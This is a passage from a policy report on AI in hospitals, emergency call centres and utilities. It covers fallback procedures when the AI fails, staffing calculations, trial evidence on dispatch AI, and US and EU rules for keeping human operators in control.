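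The hospital therefore gives each ward a test patient, a fictional record whose vital signs become dangerous every 15 minutes. The readings travel by the same route as real patients' readings, but the resulting alert goes to a separate monitoring program instead of a nurse. The alerts due at 23:45 and midnight do not arrive. After two misses, the program phones the on-call IT engineer and the night nursing supervisor, and marks every score on the wards as out of date.

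At 00:10 the supervisor declares the alert out of service, using authority the governance group granted before launch. She calls the nurse in charge of each ward and warns them that a patient may have a problem even if no alert appears. Without the test patients, the wards might not have learned of the failure until the morning handover, about seven hours later.

Nurses then score patients by hand, starting with those who had the highest scores before the failure. A British hospital would probably use the National Early Warning Score, NEWS2, from the Royal College of Physicians. It gives up to three points for each of six measurements and two more if the patient is receiving oxygen. Consider an alert patient, breathing room air, with these readings:

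| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 1 |
| Total | | 7 |

No single reading scores the maximum, but a total of seven requires an emergency response. The score is simpler than the AI and may miss patterns in laboratory results, but a nurse can calculate it with a pen. Scoring a ward of 28 patients at five minutes each takes 140 minutes, or 35 minutes for each of four staff. They can do this once, but repeating it every hour would take more than half their time, so the supervisor asks for frequent checks only on patients with high scores. The plan also assumes that nurses still score patients by hand often enough to do it well.

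The engineer reverses the update at 02:30, and the test alerts return. The supervisor continues the manual checks until nurses on every ward confirm that the AI shows the readings they have just taken. At 04:00 she puts the alert back into service and records the time.

The morning review has to find patients whom the alert should have flagged. The hospital runs the stored readings from 23:40 onwards through the AI and lists the warnings it would have given. For each patient listed, a clinician checks when staff noticed the problem, what they did and whether the delay caused harm. The AI might have missed some patients even if it had been working, so the reviewers also check every cardiac arrest, emergency call and transfer to intensive care from that night.

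They report close calls as well as harm, as Joyce and colleagues recommend, because close calls happen more often and reveal weaknesses before anybody is hurt. If the alert is a medical device in Britain, the manufacturer must tell the MHRA about any failure that might have led to death or serious deterioration, even if no patient was harmed. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower because it requires actual harm. Patients are unlikely to report the problem, since most will not know the alert exists.

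### How well do downtime procedures work?

Most of the evidence comes from failures of whole record systems. The HHS Office of Inspector General surveyed American hospitals about their contingency plans for electronic records and visited six of them. Almost all the hospitals surveyed had a written plan, but only about two-thirds reported that their plans covered all four HIPAA requirements the inspectors examined: backup, recovery, emergency-mode operation and testing. The survey is about a decade old and relies on hospitals' own reports, so it is better evidence that plans existed than that they worked.

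In *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, Larsen and colleagues (2018) searched 80,381 safety reports from an American hospital group and found 76 that explicitly described a problem while the electronic record system was down. Of these, 37 involved laboratory orders and results and 11 involved medication. In 35 of the 76 (46%), staff had not followed a downtime procedure or had none to follow. Staff had carried out the procedure successfully in only 21 (28%).

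These figures show where procedures fail but not how often, because staff rarely file a safety report about an outage that went smoothly. Many of the reported problems involved identifying patients or passing on clinical information, such as a laboratory result that reached the wrong ward or nobody at all. Paper forms can prevent such delivery failures only if somebody is responsible for carrying them.

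There is less evidence on patient outcomes. *Clinical impact of intraoperative electronic health record downtime on surgical patients* (Harrison et al., 2019) compared patients whose operations coincided with downtime with similar patients whose operations did not. Patients operated on during downtime spent somewhat longer in the operating room and in hospital, but there was no clear difference in deaths within 30 days. A team watches surgical patients throughout the operation, which may protect them when a computer fails. Patients asleep on a general ward at night have much less protection, and deterioration alerts are most useful for them.

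## What must emergency call centres have in place?

American rules require the companies that deliver 911 calls to have separate routes, backup power and monitoring, but the rules do not cover the call centres themselves. Technical standards for the centres cover answering times and staffing, and some states make parts of them compulsory. The standards measure the service callers get, whether or not the centre uses AI. The EU's AI Act regulates the AI that sorts the calls, but does not specify how many people must be ready to replace it.

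### From phone to vehicle

A call travels over the phone network to a centre, where a call-taker finds out what has happened and where. A dispatcher, often the same person, then chooses which vehicle to send. AI is now used in both call-taking and dispatch.

Many centres have started by using AI on the non-emergency line, because its calls take up so much of their time. *Celebrating the Professionals Who Answer the Call* (Roth, 2026) reports that these make up about half of all calls in Fairfax County, Virginia. In Sparks, Nevada, they made up 71% of 160,000 calls in 2025, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) and *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describe similar systems announced in August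 and October.

San Diego County's AI can answer questions, text links and transfer callers to other agencies. If it detects an emergency or can't determine how to respond, it sends the caller to the queue for a 911 operator. Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls* describes six months of testing, in which staff tried to confuse the system. The system then took real calls for five minutes at a time, then ten, then a few hours, while staff stood ready to intervene.

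Accounts differ on how much work the San Diego system saves. The sheriff's office told Police1 that the system answers up to 20% of non-emergency calls, while Motorola Solutions, which sells the county a call agent, advertises a "71% deflection rate" there. The figures may measure different things, since a call that AI routes to another person could count as deflected. The difference matters for planning because a centre that loses its AI has to absorb the calls the AI was handling.

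New Orleans lets AI answer some 911 calls about crashes. The AI asks whether the caller is reporting a crash the centre already knows about, and any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human call-taker. Tyler reports that callers who say yes are told to stay on the line if they were involved or know more, and that they may otherwise hang up. An injured driver who misunderstands that message could hang up.

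| Step | Where | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Answering non-emergency calls | San Diego County; Sparks; Anoka County, Minnesota | Complete some calls and transfer others |
| Answering 911 calls | New Orleans | Tell callers about a known crash that they may hang up |
| Transcribing | Sumter County, Florida | Show the text and flag phrases to staff |
| Translating | Sparks | Talk with non-emergency callers in more than 30 languages |
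| Detecting cardiac arrest | Copenhagen | Alert the dispatcher, who may ignore it |
| Assigning an ambulance | Two Swedish regions, in a trial | Mark the patient at highest risk; staff decide |

### What do the American rules cover?

In June 2012 a severe windstorm left millions of Americans without 911 service, some of them for days. Four centres in northern Virginia lost service completely. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, found that companies could largely have avoided this by following existing good practice. The FCC based rules on such practices in 2013.

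Those rules suited the old telephone network. Centres have since been moving to Next Generation 911, which carries calls, texts and video over internet technology, and large outages have often begun in equipment that the 2013 rules did not cover. The FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026) extended the rules in June to companies that run the new networks, location databases and gateways. The FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026) sets out the benchmarks:

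| | Older telephone equipment | Internet-based equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | No single point of failure; yearly audits | Automatic rerouting and equipment in several places |
| Backup power | 24 hours at an office serving a call centre; 72 hours at one that hosts a 911 routing switch | Continuous power and automatic switchover to a distant backup |
| Monitoring | Physically separate monitoring links and control centres | Automatic alarms spread over several places |

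The final text is weaker than the 2025 proposal on single points of failure. The FCC had proposed that internet-based networks eliminate all of them, but the final benchmark is to "reasonably mitigate" the risk. Companies may also use other measures if they are reasonably sufficient. Companies no longer have to certify their compliance every year. They will file once, within 18 months of a notice that the FCC has yet to issue under the guide's timetable, and update the filing after material changes. The FCC is still consulting on more detailed rules for exchanging calls between networks and for video calls.

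The FCC's rules took effect on 10 August 2026, but they exempt call centres and the public authorities that run 911 systems. No AI tool appears on the list of covered services. If a covered company used AI to route 911 calls, its general duty to provide reliable service would still apply. The rules do not cover an AI that answers a sheriff's non-emergency line, because the network can still deliver 911 calls if that AI fails.

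States fill part of the gap. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 83* requires each centre to have at least four hours of backup power and to test it monthly. That power would keep a centre's own computers running, but not a vendor's AI in a distant data centre or the internet connection to it.

NENA, an association of 911 professionals, sets the main standard for answering calls. Centres must answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and should answer 95% within 20, according to Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*. The Utah Communications Authority requires centres to meet both figures as a minimum. A call counts as answered when "two-way communication can begin". The wording does not require a human to answer, so a centre might count a call as answered when its AI picks up.

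NFPA, an American body that writes fire-safety standards, sets rules for emergency call centres. NFPA (2022) merged its standards on communications systems and staff qualifications into NFPA 1225. According to Firehouse's *Fire Dispatch*, the older systems standard, NFPA 1221, required at least two people on duty at all times and enough staff to meet call-processing times. Two people are far too few to take over an AI's work in a busy county. Security Sales & Integration's *How Well Do You Know NFPA 1221?* lists a chapter on automated dispatch systems, which might apply to AI built into those systems.

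Centres that follow a standard seem to work faster. NFPA Journal (2023) reports an average processing time of 1 minute 18 seconds in centres that followed a standard such as NFPA 1225, compared with nearly 7 minutes in those that did not. Better-funded centres may be more likely to adopt standards, so the standards may not explain the whole difference.

Guidance specific to AI is at an earlier stage. *APCO Seeks Working Group Members*, from the professional association APCO International, announced work on a best-practice standard for AI in emergency centres, whose topics include training, cybersecurity and implementation. The association's *APCO Announces the Final Approval and Publication of Quality Assurance* reports that it has also added advice on AI to its 2025 standard for checking the quality of call handling. Quality checks can reveal that an AI mishandled past calls, but they don't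 provide staff to answer incoming ones.

### Which emergency-call AI is high-risk in the EU?

Annex III of the AI Act covers AI intended to evaluate or classify emergency calls, or to carry out or prioritise the dispatch of police, firefighters or medical aid. It also covers systems that triage emergency patients.

The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples on both sides of the line:

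| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Assigning urgency to calls to 112, the EU's emergency number | Transcribing unclear calls and picking out keywords |
| Listening for signs of a life-threatening emergency and alerting the call-taker | Simulating emergencies to train staff |
| Finding life-threatening calls in a queue | Reporting traffic or lost connections on the emergency-call network |
| Recommending where to send crews during a wildfire | Forecasting floods or fires in general |

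The Act's exemption for minor tasks applies here too. One exempt system interprets weather data so that commanders can decide where to place firefighters in advance. The Commission regards this task as preparatory because human analysts and the commander evaluate the result. But a tool that identifies urgent calls in a queue remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

A small change can turn transcription into evaluation. Software that displays "chest pain" in a transcript is outside the high-risk category, but it is probably inside if it highlights the words as a sign of a medical emergency. Sumter County's system flags such phrases, so it would probably be high-risk in Europe. An AI that answers only a non-emergency line is harder to classify. The draft defines an emergency communication as one meant to get emergency relief, which most of these callers do not want. But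 the AI has to recognise the few who do, which is a way of evaluating calls.

The Commission excludes the network tool because it is not "inherently responsible for triggering harmful outcomes", even though the tool may affect whether the service is available. That reasoning looks weak after the Optus failure. The category mainly protects against wrong decisions about calls, and much less against calls that nobody receives.

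### Why did an accurate alert change so little in Copenhagen?

The best-known trial of AI in emergency calls ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019 and tested software for detecting cardiac arrest. Cardiac arrest is a good test because the patient needs chest compressions at once, and the caller can start them only if the dispatcher recognises the problem. The software transcribed speech and recalculated the probability of an arrest every second.

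Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, randomly divided the calls in which the model suspected an arrest into two groups. Dispatchers saw an alert in one group, while in the other the computer recorded the alert but did not display it. The main comparison used the 654 calls that the team confirmed as cardiac arrests through Denmark's cardiac arrest registry.

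Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without. The difference was not statistically significant, and recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups.

Yet the model was better than the dispatchers at finding arrests. Across all the calls it processed, it identified 85.0% of them, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. Several things kept this from helping:

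- **There was little room to improve.** The trial included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of these unaided. The researchers had planned the trial's size around a ten-point improvement, which was impossible from that starting point. A small benefit could have gone undetected.
- **Most alerts were false.** Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were real arrests, so dispatchers had good reason to doubt them.
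- **Dispatchers did not act on some correct alerts.** They missed 22 arrests despite seeing one. If they had accepted every alert immediately, they would have recognised arrests about 20 seconds sooner.
- **The alert gave no reasons.** *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool did not explain its predictions. This may have made true alerts harder to tell from false ones, though the trial did not test that.

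Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each additional arrest. That might be worthwhile on a quiet day, but not when no ambulances are free.

The model in the trial processed only 74.7% of the 226,130 calls because of downtime. Dispatchers could carry on without it because it only advised them and they still questioned every caller themselves. If an AI had been answering calls alone, the same downtime would have left about a quarter of callers without an answer.

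### What have newer studies found?

In a Swedish trial, AI had a more specific task: it helped dispatchers decide which of several waiting low-priority patients should get the next free ambulance. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 such situations in two regions. In one group, the software marked the patient at highest risk. The dispatcher then made the decision after conferring with the nurses who had taken the calls.

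The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient who turned out to have the highest NEWS2 early-warning score. Staff chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with the AI and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so the task is difficult for both people and software.

Staff sent the ambulance to the AI's choice in 80.9% of cases. This AI had more influence than the Copenhagen alert, perhaps because it helped with a decision the dispatcher had to make anyway instead of interrupting a conversation. But the evidence is fragile. The trial ended early, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data could change whether the result was statistically significant. They also had to retrain the model early in the study because its performance seemed to be slipping.

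In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies published since 2021, of which only the Danish and Swedish trials were randomised. Eleven studies developed models from past data, but none of the eleven tested its model on independent data from elsewhere. In a Swedish study of a cardiac-arrest detector in real use, the detector recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. In a Danish analysis, missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing, or language barriers.

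Neither randomised trial tested an AI that answers calls by itself, the use now spreading through American centres. The evidence on that use comes mostly from the centres and their suppliers. *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that callers in San Diego waited an average of 128 seconds on one Tuesday after the launch, compared with 211 on the same day a year earlier. The result is encouraging, but it covers only two days, and waiting times cannot show how many urgent calls the AI misjudged.

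Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers make the final decision and have fallback procedures for low-confidence predictions, incomplete audio and system interruptions. A centre whose AI answers calls alone needs procedures for dangerous calls that sound routine and for a sudden loss of the AI when the centre is busiest.

### When a routine call turns out to be an emergency

Suppose a woman calls the non-emergency number to ask which clinic is open, and mentions that her husband has fallen asleep in his chair and is snoring strangely. The snoring could be noisy gasping, which can be a sign of cardiac arrest, but she has not used any word that sounds like an emergency. An AI that tries to answer her question would send her a list of clinics and could miss the emergency.

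A safer system would transfer the call as soon as the caller mentioned someone's breathing, without trying to diagnose the problem. It would also transfer the call if the caller stopped talking, asked for a human or gave an answer the AI did not understand. New Orleans applies a simple version of this principle by returning everyone who does not say yes.

The transfer should also put the woman in the 911 queue, not at the back of the non-emergency queue. Calls to an ordinary ten-digit number usually lack the automatic location data that comes with a 911 call, so the AI should ask for her address at the start. It should pass the address and transcript to the call-taker and keep the line open until a person speaks. If nobody answers within a few seconds, the phone system should try another operator or a neighbouring centre.

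NENA's standard applies to 911 calls, so the time a caller spends talking to an AI on another line probably doesn't count towards the 15-second answering target. A centre should still measure the whole delay, from the first ring until a person answers. It should also review a sample of the calls that the AI completed without a transfer, because any emergency the AI missed would be among them.

### When the AI fails during a storm

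Anoka County's emergency call centre receives about 1,100 calls a day, two-thirds of them non-emergency. Its director told CBS News (*Anoka County to start using AI dispatcher for non-emergency calls*) that four building fires and a grass fire had overwhelmed staff in a single day. Suppose that a storm triples the centre's average hourly volume, to roughly 45 emergency and 90 non-emergency calls, and that each call that reaches a person takes three minutes, including typing.

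Call centres calculate staffing with a formula called Erlang C. The Los Angeles police used an Erlang calculator to estimate that 332 emergency calls an hour require 100 operators over 24 hours, according to LAPD (2026). The formula starts with the load, *a*, which is the number of calls per hour multiplied by the length of a call in hours. With the AI down, *a* is 135 × 0.05 = 6.75, so at least seven people are needed merely to keep up. The probability that all *N* call-takers are busy is:

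C = X ÷ (X + Y), where X = (a^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − a), and Y is the sum of a^k ÷ k! for k from 0 to N − 1.

If 911 calls go to the front of the queue but call-takers finish the call they are on, the share of 911 callers who wait longer than 15 seconds is C × e^(−(N − 2.25)/12). The 2.25 is the load from emergency calls alone, and the exponent is divided by 12 because 15 seconds is one-twelfth of a three-minute call. The table shows the smallest *N* that keeps the share below 10%.

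| State of the AI | Calls reaching people per hour | Load | Call-takers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes 70% of non-emergency calls | 72 | 3.60 | 7 |
| Completes 20% of non-emergency calls | 117 | 5.85 | 9 |
| Down | 135 | 6.75 | 10 |

When the AI fails, the centre needs one more person if the AI normally completes 20% of these calls, as in San Diego, and three more if it completes 70%. With only seven people on duty, C is 0.895 and about 60% of 911 callers would wait longer than 15 seconds. Putting emergencies first doesn't solve this, because a 911 caller still has to wait if everyone is already on a non-emergency call.

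The supervisor could reserve five of the seven for 911 calls, and by the same formula they would answer about 93% within 15 seconds. The other two could take only 40 of the 90 non-emergency calls an hour, so the woman with the snoring husband might be among the 50 left waiting. A recorded message telling anyone in danger to hang up and dial 911 would help some callers, but not her, because she doesn't know it is an emergency.

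The AI can leave a centre short of call-takers without failing. Storms bring unusual calls, such as reports of downed power lines and flooded roads, and the AI passes these to people when its confidence is low. If its share of calls fell from 70% to 20%, the centre would need nine call-takers instead of seven, even though every system appeared to be working.

So the fallback in this example works only if ten trained people can start answering phones within minutes, with ten working desks and enough phone lines. Keeping three extra seats filled all year would take about 13 full-time employees (3 × 168 hours a week ÷ 40), not counting cover for holidays and sickness. Most centres would have to rely on people they can call in. San Diego is training ten people to answer non-emergency calls from home, and they could serve as such a reserve. However, Figueroa reports that 17 of San Diego's 115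 dispatcher posts were vacant, and a storm that cuts the centre's internet connection may also cut the home workers' connections. A neighbouring centre can take overflow calls only if the same storm has not filled its own queue.

Transferring calls to human call-takers should not depend on the AI. If the AI does not answer within two rings, the phone system should automatically send the call to the human queue. An automated test call every minute would detect an AI that answers but cannot hold a conversation.

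NENA's standard calls for centres to check their answering times at least monthly, but monthly figures could hide the delays in the example. In the storm hour, 27 of the 45 emergency callers would wait too long, but they would make up only 0.25% of the county's roughly 11,000 emergency calls that month. To find the problem sooner, a centre can turn its AI off for an hour on a busy afternoon, with extra staff standing by, and count how many people it needs to answer 911 calls on time.

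## What is expected of power, water and transport operators?

The most detailed guidance on AI for power, water and transport operators is voluntary. The binding rules are mostly older and do not mention AI. For example, they require the organisations that run the high-voltage grid to have a backup for their control room, and water utilities to take samples by hand when certain instruments break. These rules protect the service whatever equipment fails, so they also cover some AI failures. In nuclear power and rail, a regulator also reviews much of the safety equipment before operators can use it.

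### Where AI sits in an industrial system

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which ranks computers and devices by their distance from the physical process. CISA, ASD's ACSC and partner agencies use the model in their December 2025 joint guidance to show where AI is or could be used.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, valves and motors | Sensor data train the models |
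| 1: Local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | Detecting anomalies, balancing loads, keeping a safe state |
| 2: Local supervision | Screens and software for watching one process | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Systems that store and analyse data from the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office computers | Language models and AI agents that analyse data or organise work |

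Up to level 3, most AI is predictive, meaning it learns from past measurements to estimate a number or a category. Large language models mostly run on the business networks, sometimes with data copied from the plant. A poor maintenance report from one of these language models wastes a few hours of an engineer's time, whereas a faulty model in a level 1 controller could change a pump's speed before anyone has checked the model's output.

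However, operators cannot reliably judge how much harm an AI system could do by how directly it controls machinery. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses machine learning to forecast how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, from two hours to a week ahead. The forecasts do not control any equipment, but if they were too high on a hot evening, staff could be counting on power that did not exist.

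AI can also bypass the model's layers. A traditional controller exchanges data with the level above it, and barriers separate the plant from the office network and the internet. A controller with built-in AI that needs the vendor's cloud has a direct connection out of the plant. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. If that AI fails, the operator loses the AI's warnings but the machinery keeps running.

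### What do the security agencies advise?

The agencies say that before buying AI, operators should check whether an established technology would meet the need, because AI adds complexity and new ways to fail. The guidance includes a fictional assessment of AI that predicts failures of an industrial generator. The AI has to give 30 days' warning, and the project succeeds if downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Setting such targets in advance lets the operator judge the AI's performance against them later. But the only risk listed in the example is that staff might replace equipment too early. A failure that the AI missed would probably be worse, especially if engineers had stopped their own inspections.

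The agencies' firmest advice is not to let language models make decisions about physical safety. Two reasons for caution are that these models can hallucinate and that they usually have some randomness built in, so the same question can produce different answers. An operator following the advice could still use a language model to search manuals or draft work orders.

The boundary is less clear when the model recommends and a person decides. In a paper published four months before the guidance, ERCOT suggested that language models could interpret the state of the grid in an emergency and recommend actions such as load shedding (cutting off some customers to prevent a wider blackout). ERCOT acknowledged that the models' randomness limits their reliability in critical applications, and it wants experts to oversee them. This is formally compatible with the agencies' advice because a person would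 make the decision, but an operator in a hurry might approve the recommendation without scrutinizing it.

For other kinds of AI, the agencies give no figures for the thresholds at which operators should return to non-AI methods. An error that is tolerable in a maintenance forecast could be dangerous in a pump controller. A utility might go back to its older load forecast once the AI's error has exceeded 3% for an hour (an illustrative figure). That works only if the older forecast is still running and somebody is comparing the AI's forecast with actual demand.

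To choose a threshold, operators also need to know how often the AI is wrong in normal use. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise them to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose an AI monitors 1,000 transformers, ten of which will fail this year. If it flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones, it will produce about 59 warnings, of which about 50 are false. A utility that expects this can send someone to inspect each flagged transformer. Otherwise, it may conclude after 20 false warnings that the AI is broken and switch it off, even though the AI is working as designed.

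When the AI fails or crosses a threshold, the process should revert to traditional automation or to manual work. The agencies do not say which is better. Automation makes more sense where conditions change faster than people can react, as in voltage control. Manual work may be enough for scheduling repairs. Operators should also list every component that relies on the AI, because switching off one model may cut off another program's input. Their emergency plans should include a way to bypass or replace the AI.

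Much of the remaining advice concerns what to demand from vendors, such as operator control over AI features and the option of running without the vendor's cloud. Operators can still choose a product that needs the cloud, but they have to plan for a lost connection. The agencies also want vendors to tell customers about any signs they find that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Without such a term in the contract, a water company might not learn of a defect its vendor already knows about until the defect causes an accident.

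Small utilities may struggle to get these terms. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, that small electric utilities often lack the negotiating power to have providers adjust their products. Small utilities also tend to buy AI inside commercial tools, which leaves them dependent on the supplier's design, while larger utilities can build their own tools or test several products first.

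All of this is voluntary, as is NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure. Operators also cannot simply look for a certified product. The agencies note that current international AI standards mainly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial sites.

### Electricity: little on AI, much on control rooms

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations says the human operator should have the final input. Unlike a standard, the white paper does not require anyone to give the operator that role. NERC has apparently not published a successor.

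NERC's later work on binding standards deals with AI mainly as a source of electricity demand. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered it to prepare mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing loads, as Patel reported in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). NERC submitted proposals in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). One concern is that switching to backup power when the voltage dips is sensible for a single data centre but can destabilise the grid when many do it at once. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid in northern Virginia this way.

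AI that utilities themselves use has no comparable rules. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expect standards to develop more slowly than adoption. They suggest matching safeguards to the consequences. AI that disconnects lines to protect the grid may need a fallback and a manual mode, while AI that writes customers' energy reports can run with less supervision.

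The standards for control rooms are much firmer. FERC says that once it approves a reliability standard, NERC can enforce it under FERC's oversight, or FERC can enforce it independently. Federal law allows fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation. The standard closest to a fallback requirement is NERC's *EOP-008-2*, which covers the loss of a control centre. The organisations that run the high-voltage grid must have a plan for continuing their work elsewhere, and the backup must be fully working within two hours. The plan must state who can decide to activate it and what staff will do until the backup is working.

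Other NERC standards cover monitoring and require transmission operators to ensure that a "real-time assessment" happens at least every 30 minutes. The assessment checks whether the grid is within its limits and would stay within them if, for example, an important line failed. The standards do not prescribe the software, so AI could do part of the work. If the AI failed, the operator would have at most 30 minutes to produce the next assessment another way.

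| What the grid's operators must do | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Have the backup control centre fully working | Within 2 hours of losing the main one |
| Test the backup | Every year, for at least 2 continuous hours |
| Assess the state of the grid | At least every 30 minutes |
| Test the main control centre's redundant data links | At least every 90 days |
| Start restoring redundancy if that test fails | Within 2 hours |

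NERC also requires a separate monitor that notifies staff when the alarm software fails. The need for this became clear in August 2003, when the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without any sign on the operators' screens. They did not realise for more than an hour that they were missing alarms, and the blackout that followed affected about 50 million people. The monitor would help if an AI alarm tool stopped running, but it would not necessarily detect one that kept running and ranked a critical alarm below a trivial one.

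A transmission company's plan under EOP-008-2 has to cover the tools that staff need for awareness of the grid. If the company relied on an AI tool for this, it would need the tool, or an adequate substitute, at its backup site too. The main and backup centres must not depend on each other, but the standard does not explicitly forbid both from depending on the same outside supplier. A single failure at an AI company could therefore, in principle, affect both. Grid security rules make such shared dependence harder by limiting the use of cloud services.

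These standards apply to the high-voltage grid, not to most of the local networks that deliver power to homes. A local utility could lose its AI system for rerouting power around faults without breaking any of the time limits in the table.

### Nuclear power, rail and water compared

Regulators have the most say over safety equipment in nuclear power, while American water utilities make their own decisions about most AI. The table compares the American rules.

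| Sector | Who approves the AI | What authority it may have |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant for minor changes; the federal regulator for changes that significantly affect safety | It may advise, but licensed operators handle the reactor controls |
| Rail | The federal regulator, if the AI is part of a train-control system that needs certification | It could control trains if the railway proved the system safe |
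| Water | Usually the utility; the state reviews treatment plant designs | It may run equipment automatically, within the limits of the state's design rules |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long allowed only licensed operators, and trainees under their supervision, to handle a reactor's controls. Equipment that could indirectly change the reactor's power can be used only with a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. A plant can make some changes without NRC approval, but not ones that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or a safety system malfunction. An AI that adjusted the reactor by itself would therefore face a long review. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so the details may change.

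The NRC's 2023 AI strategy defines four levels of increasing authority for AI: providing insight without affecting plant safety, recommending actions for a person to carry out, acting under human supervision, and operating without supervision. The NRC uses the scale to plan its reviews, and the scale does not authorise AI at any level. Use has begun at the low end of the scale. In 2024, the Diablo Canyon plant in California began introducing a generative AI tool that searches the plant's documents.

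American railways need certification from the Federal Railroad Administration for positive train control, which stops a train automatically if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or is going too fast. The railway has to submit a safety plan and show how the system behaves when parts of it fail. If the equipment on a train breaks down during a journey, the law usually allows the train to continue under restrictions that include lower speeds, which is a form of graceful degradation. In the EU, an independent body has to assess how a railway has managed the risks of a significant technical change.

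No rule bans machine learning from train control outright, but it is hard to prove that a learned model will behave safely in every situation. Railways can instead use conventional software, which is easier to certify and has run driverless metros for decades. If a system fails, they can usually stop the train, although that leaves passengers without a service, as in Victoria during the Telstra outage.

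American water utilities have the most freedom. A 2018 federal law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their electronic and automated systems, prepare an emergency response plan, and review both every five years. It does not require them to get approval for AI. A utility would generally need the state's permission to change how a treatment plant works, but probably not to add software that recommends when to run the pumps.

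Some water rules specify what a utility must do when equipment fails. Large utilities that filter river or lake water must continuously measure the cloudiness of the water leaving each filter, which shows whether the filter is working. If the instrument fails, staff must take samples by hand every four hours and repair it within five working days. No federal rule sets a similar backup procedure and repair deadline for a water utility's AI.

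*Recommended Standards for Water Works*, which ten US states and Ontario developed together, is stricter about plants that run without staff on site. Such a plant must shut down automatically after a major alarm, and nobody may use automation to restart it remotely. Staff must be able to operate every treatment function manually, and a certified operator has to be on standby within a reasonable distance. These conditions would apply equally to an AI controller. They bind a utility only where its state has adopted them. A shutdown is also safe only while the town's storage tanks hold enough water.

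Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI can handle uncertainty that resembles its training data but struggles with cascading failures and crises. This is a reason to limit its authority even where it normally performs well. They propose assigning each sector one of four forms of oversight, according to the complexity of the task, the level of risk and the severity of the consequences. This is more sensible than one rule for all infrastructure, but the AI's authority should probably depend on the task as well as the sector. For example, AI that searches documents at a nuclear plant needs less supervision than AI that controls a small town's chlorine pump.

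### Is adoption outrunning the safeguards?

Pendleton and colleagues argue that it is, in their December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They are partly concerned about circular dependence, since the infrastructure that relies on AI also supplies the electricity, water and telecommunications that AI needs. For example, a utility might rely on AI in a distant data centre to plan how to restore power after a blackout. If the blackout also cut the data centre's power or its connection, the utility would not have the plan when it needed it.

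They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to intervene or reverse course. They argue for acting soon because adding safeguards may be prohibitively expensive once utilities have built their operations around AI. This argument is persuasive where adopting AI removes the old way of working, but weaker for a tool that runs alongside existing software, since the utility can still stop using it.

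Evidence on how quickly operators are adopting AI is mixed. ERCOT described its own adoption as slow, partly because engineers hesitate to trust models whose reasoning they cannot inspect. PJM, another large American grid operator, similarly wrote in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it sees enormous potential in AI but does not expect to realise it quickly. Both accounts predate the latest models. Small utilities may be moving faster. Stewart and colleagues report that many have rapidly adopted cloud technology, and probably AI, because regulators supervise them less closely. The gap between adoption and safeguards may therefore be widest at small utilities, which have the least bargaining power and the fewest binding rules.

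It is hard to be more certain without a good measure of dependence on AI. RAND Europe is developing a monitoring framework for Britain that would separately measure how much AI an organisation uses, what could make that use fragile, and how well the organisation has prepared. Measuring these separately is useful because heavy use with a rehearsed fallback could be safer than light use without one.

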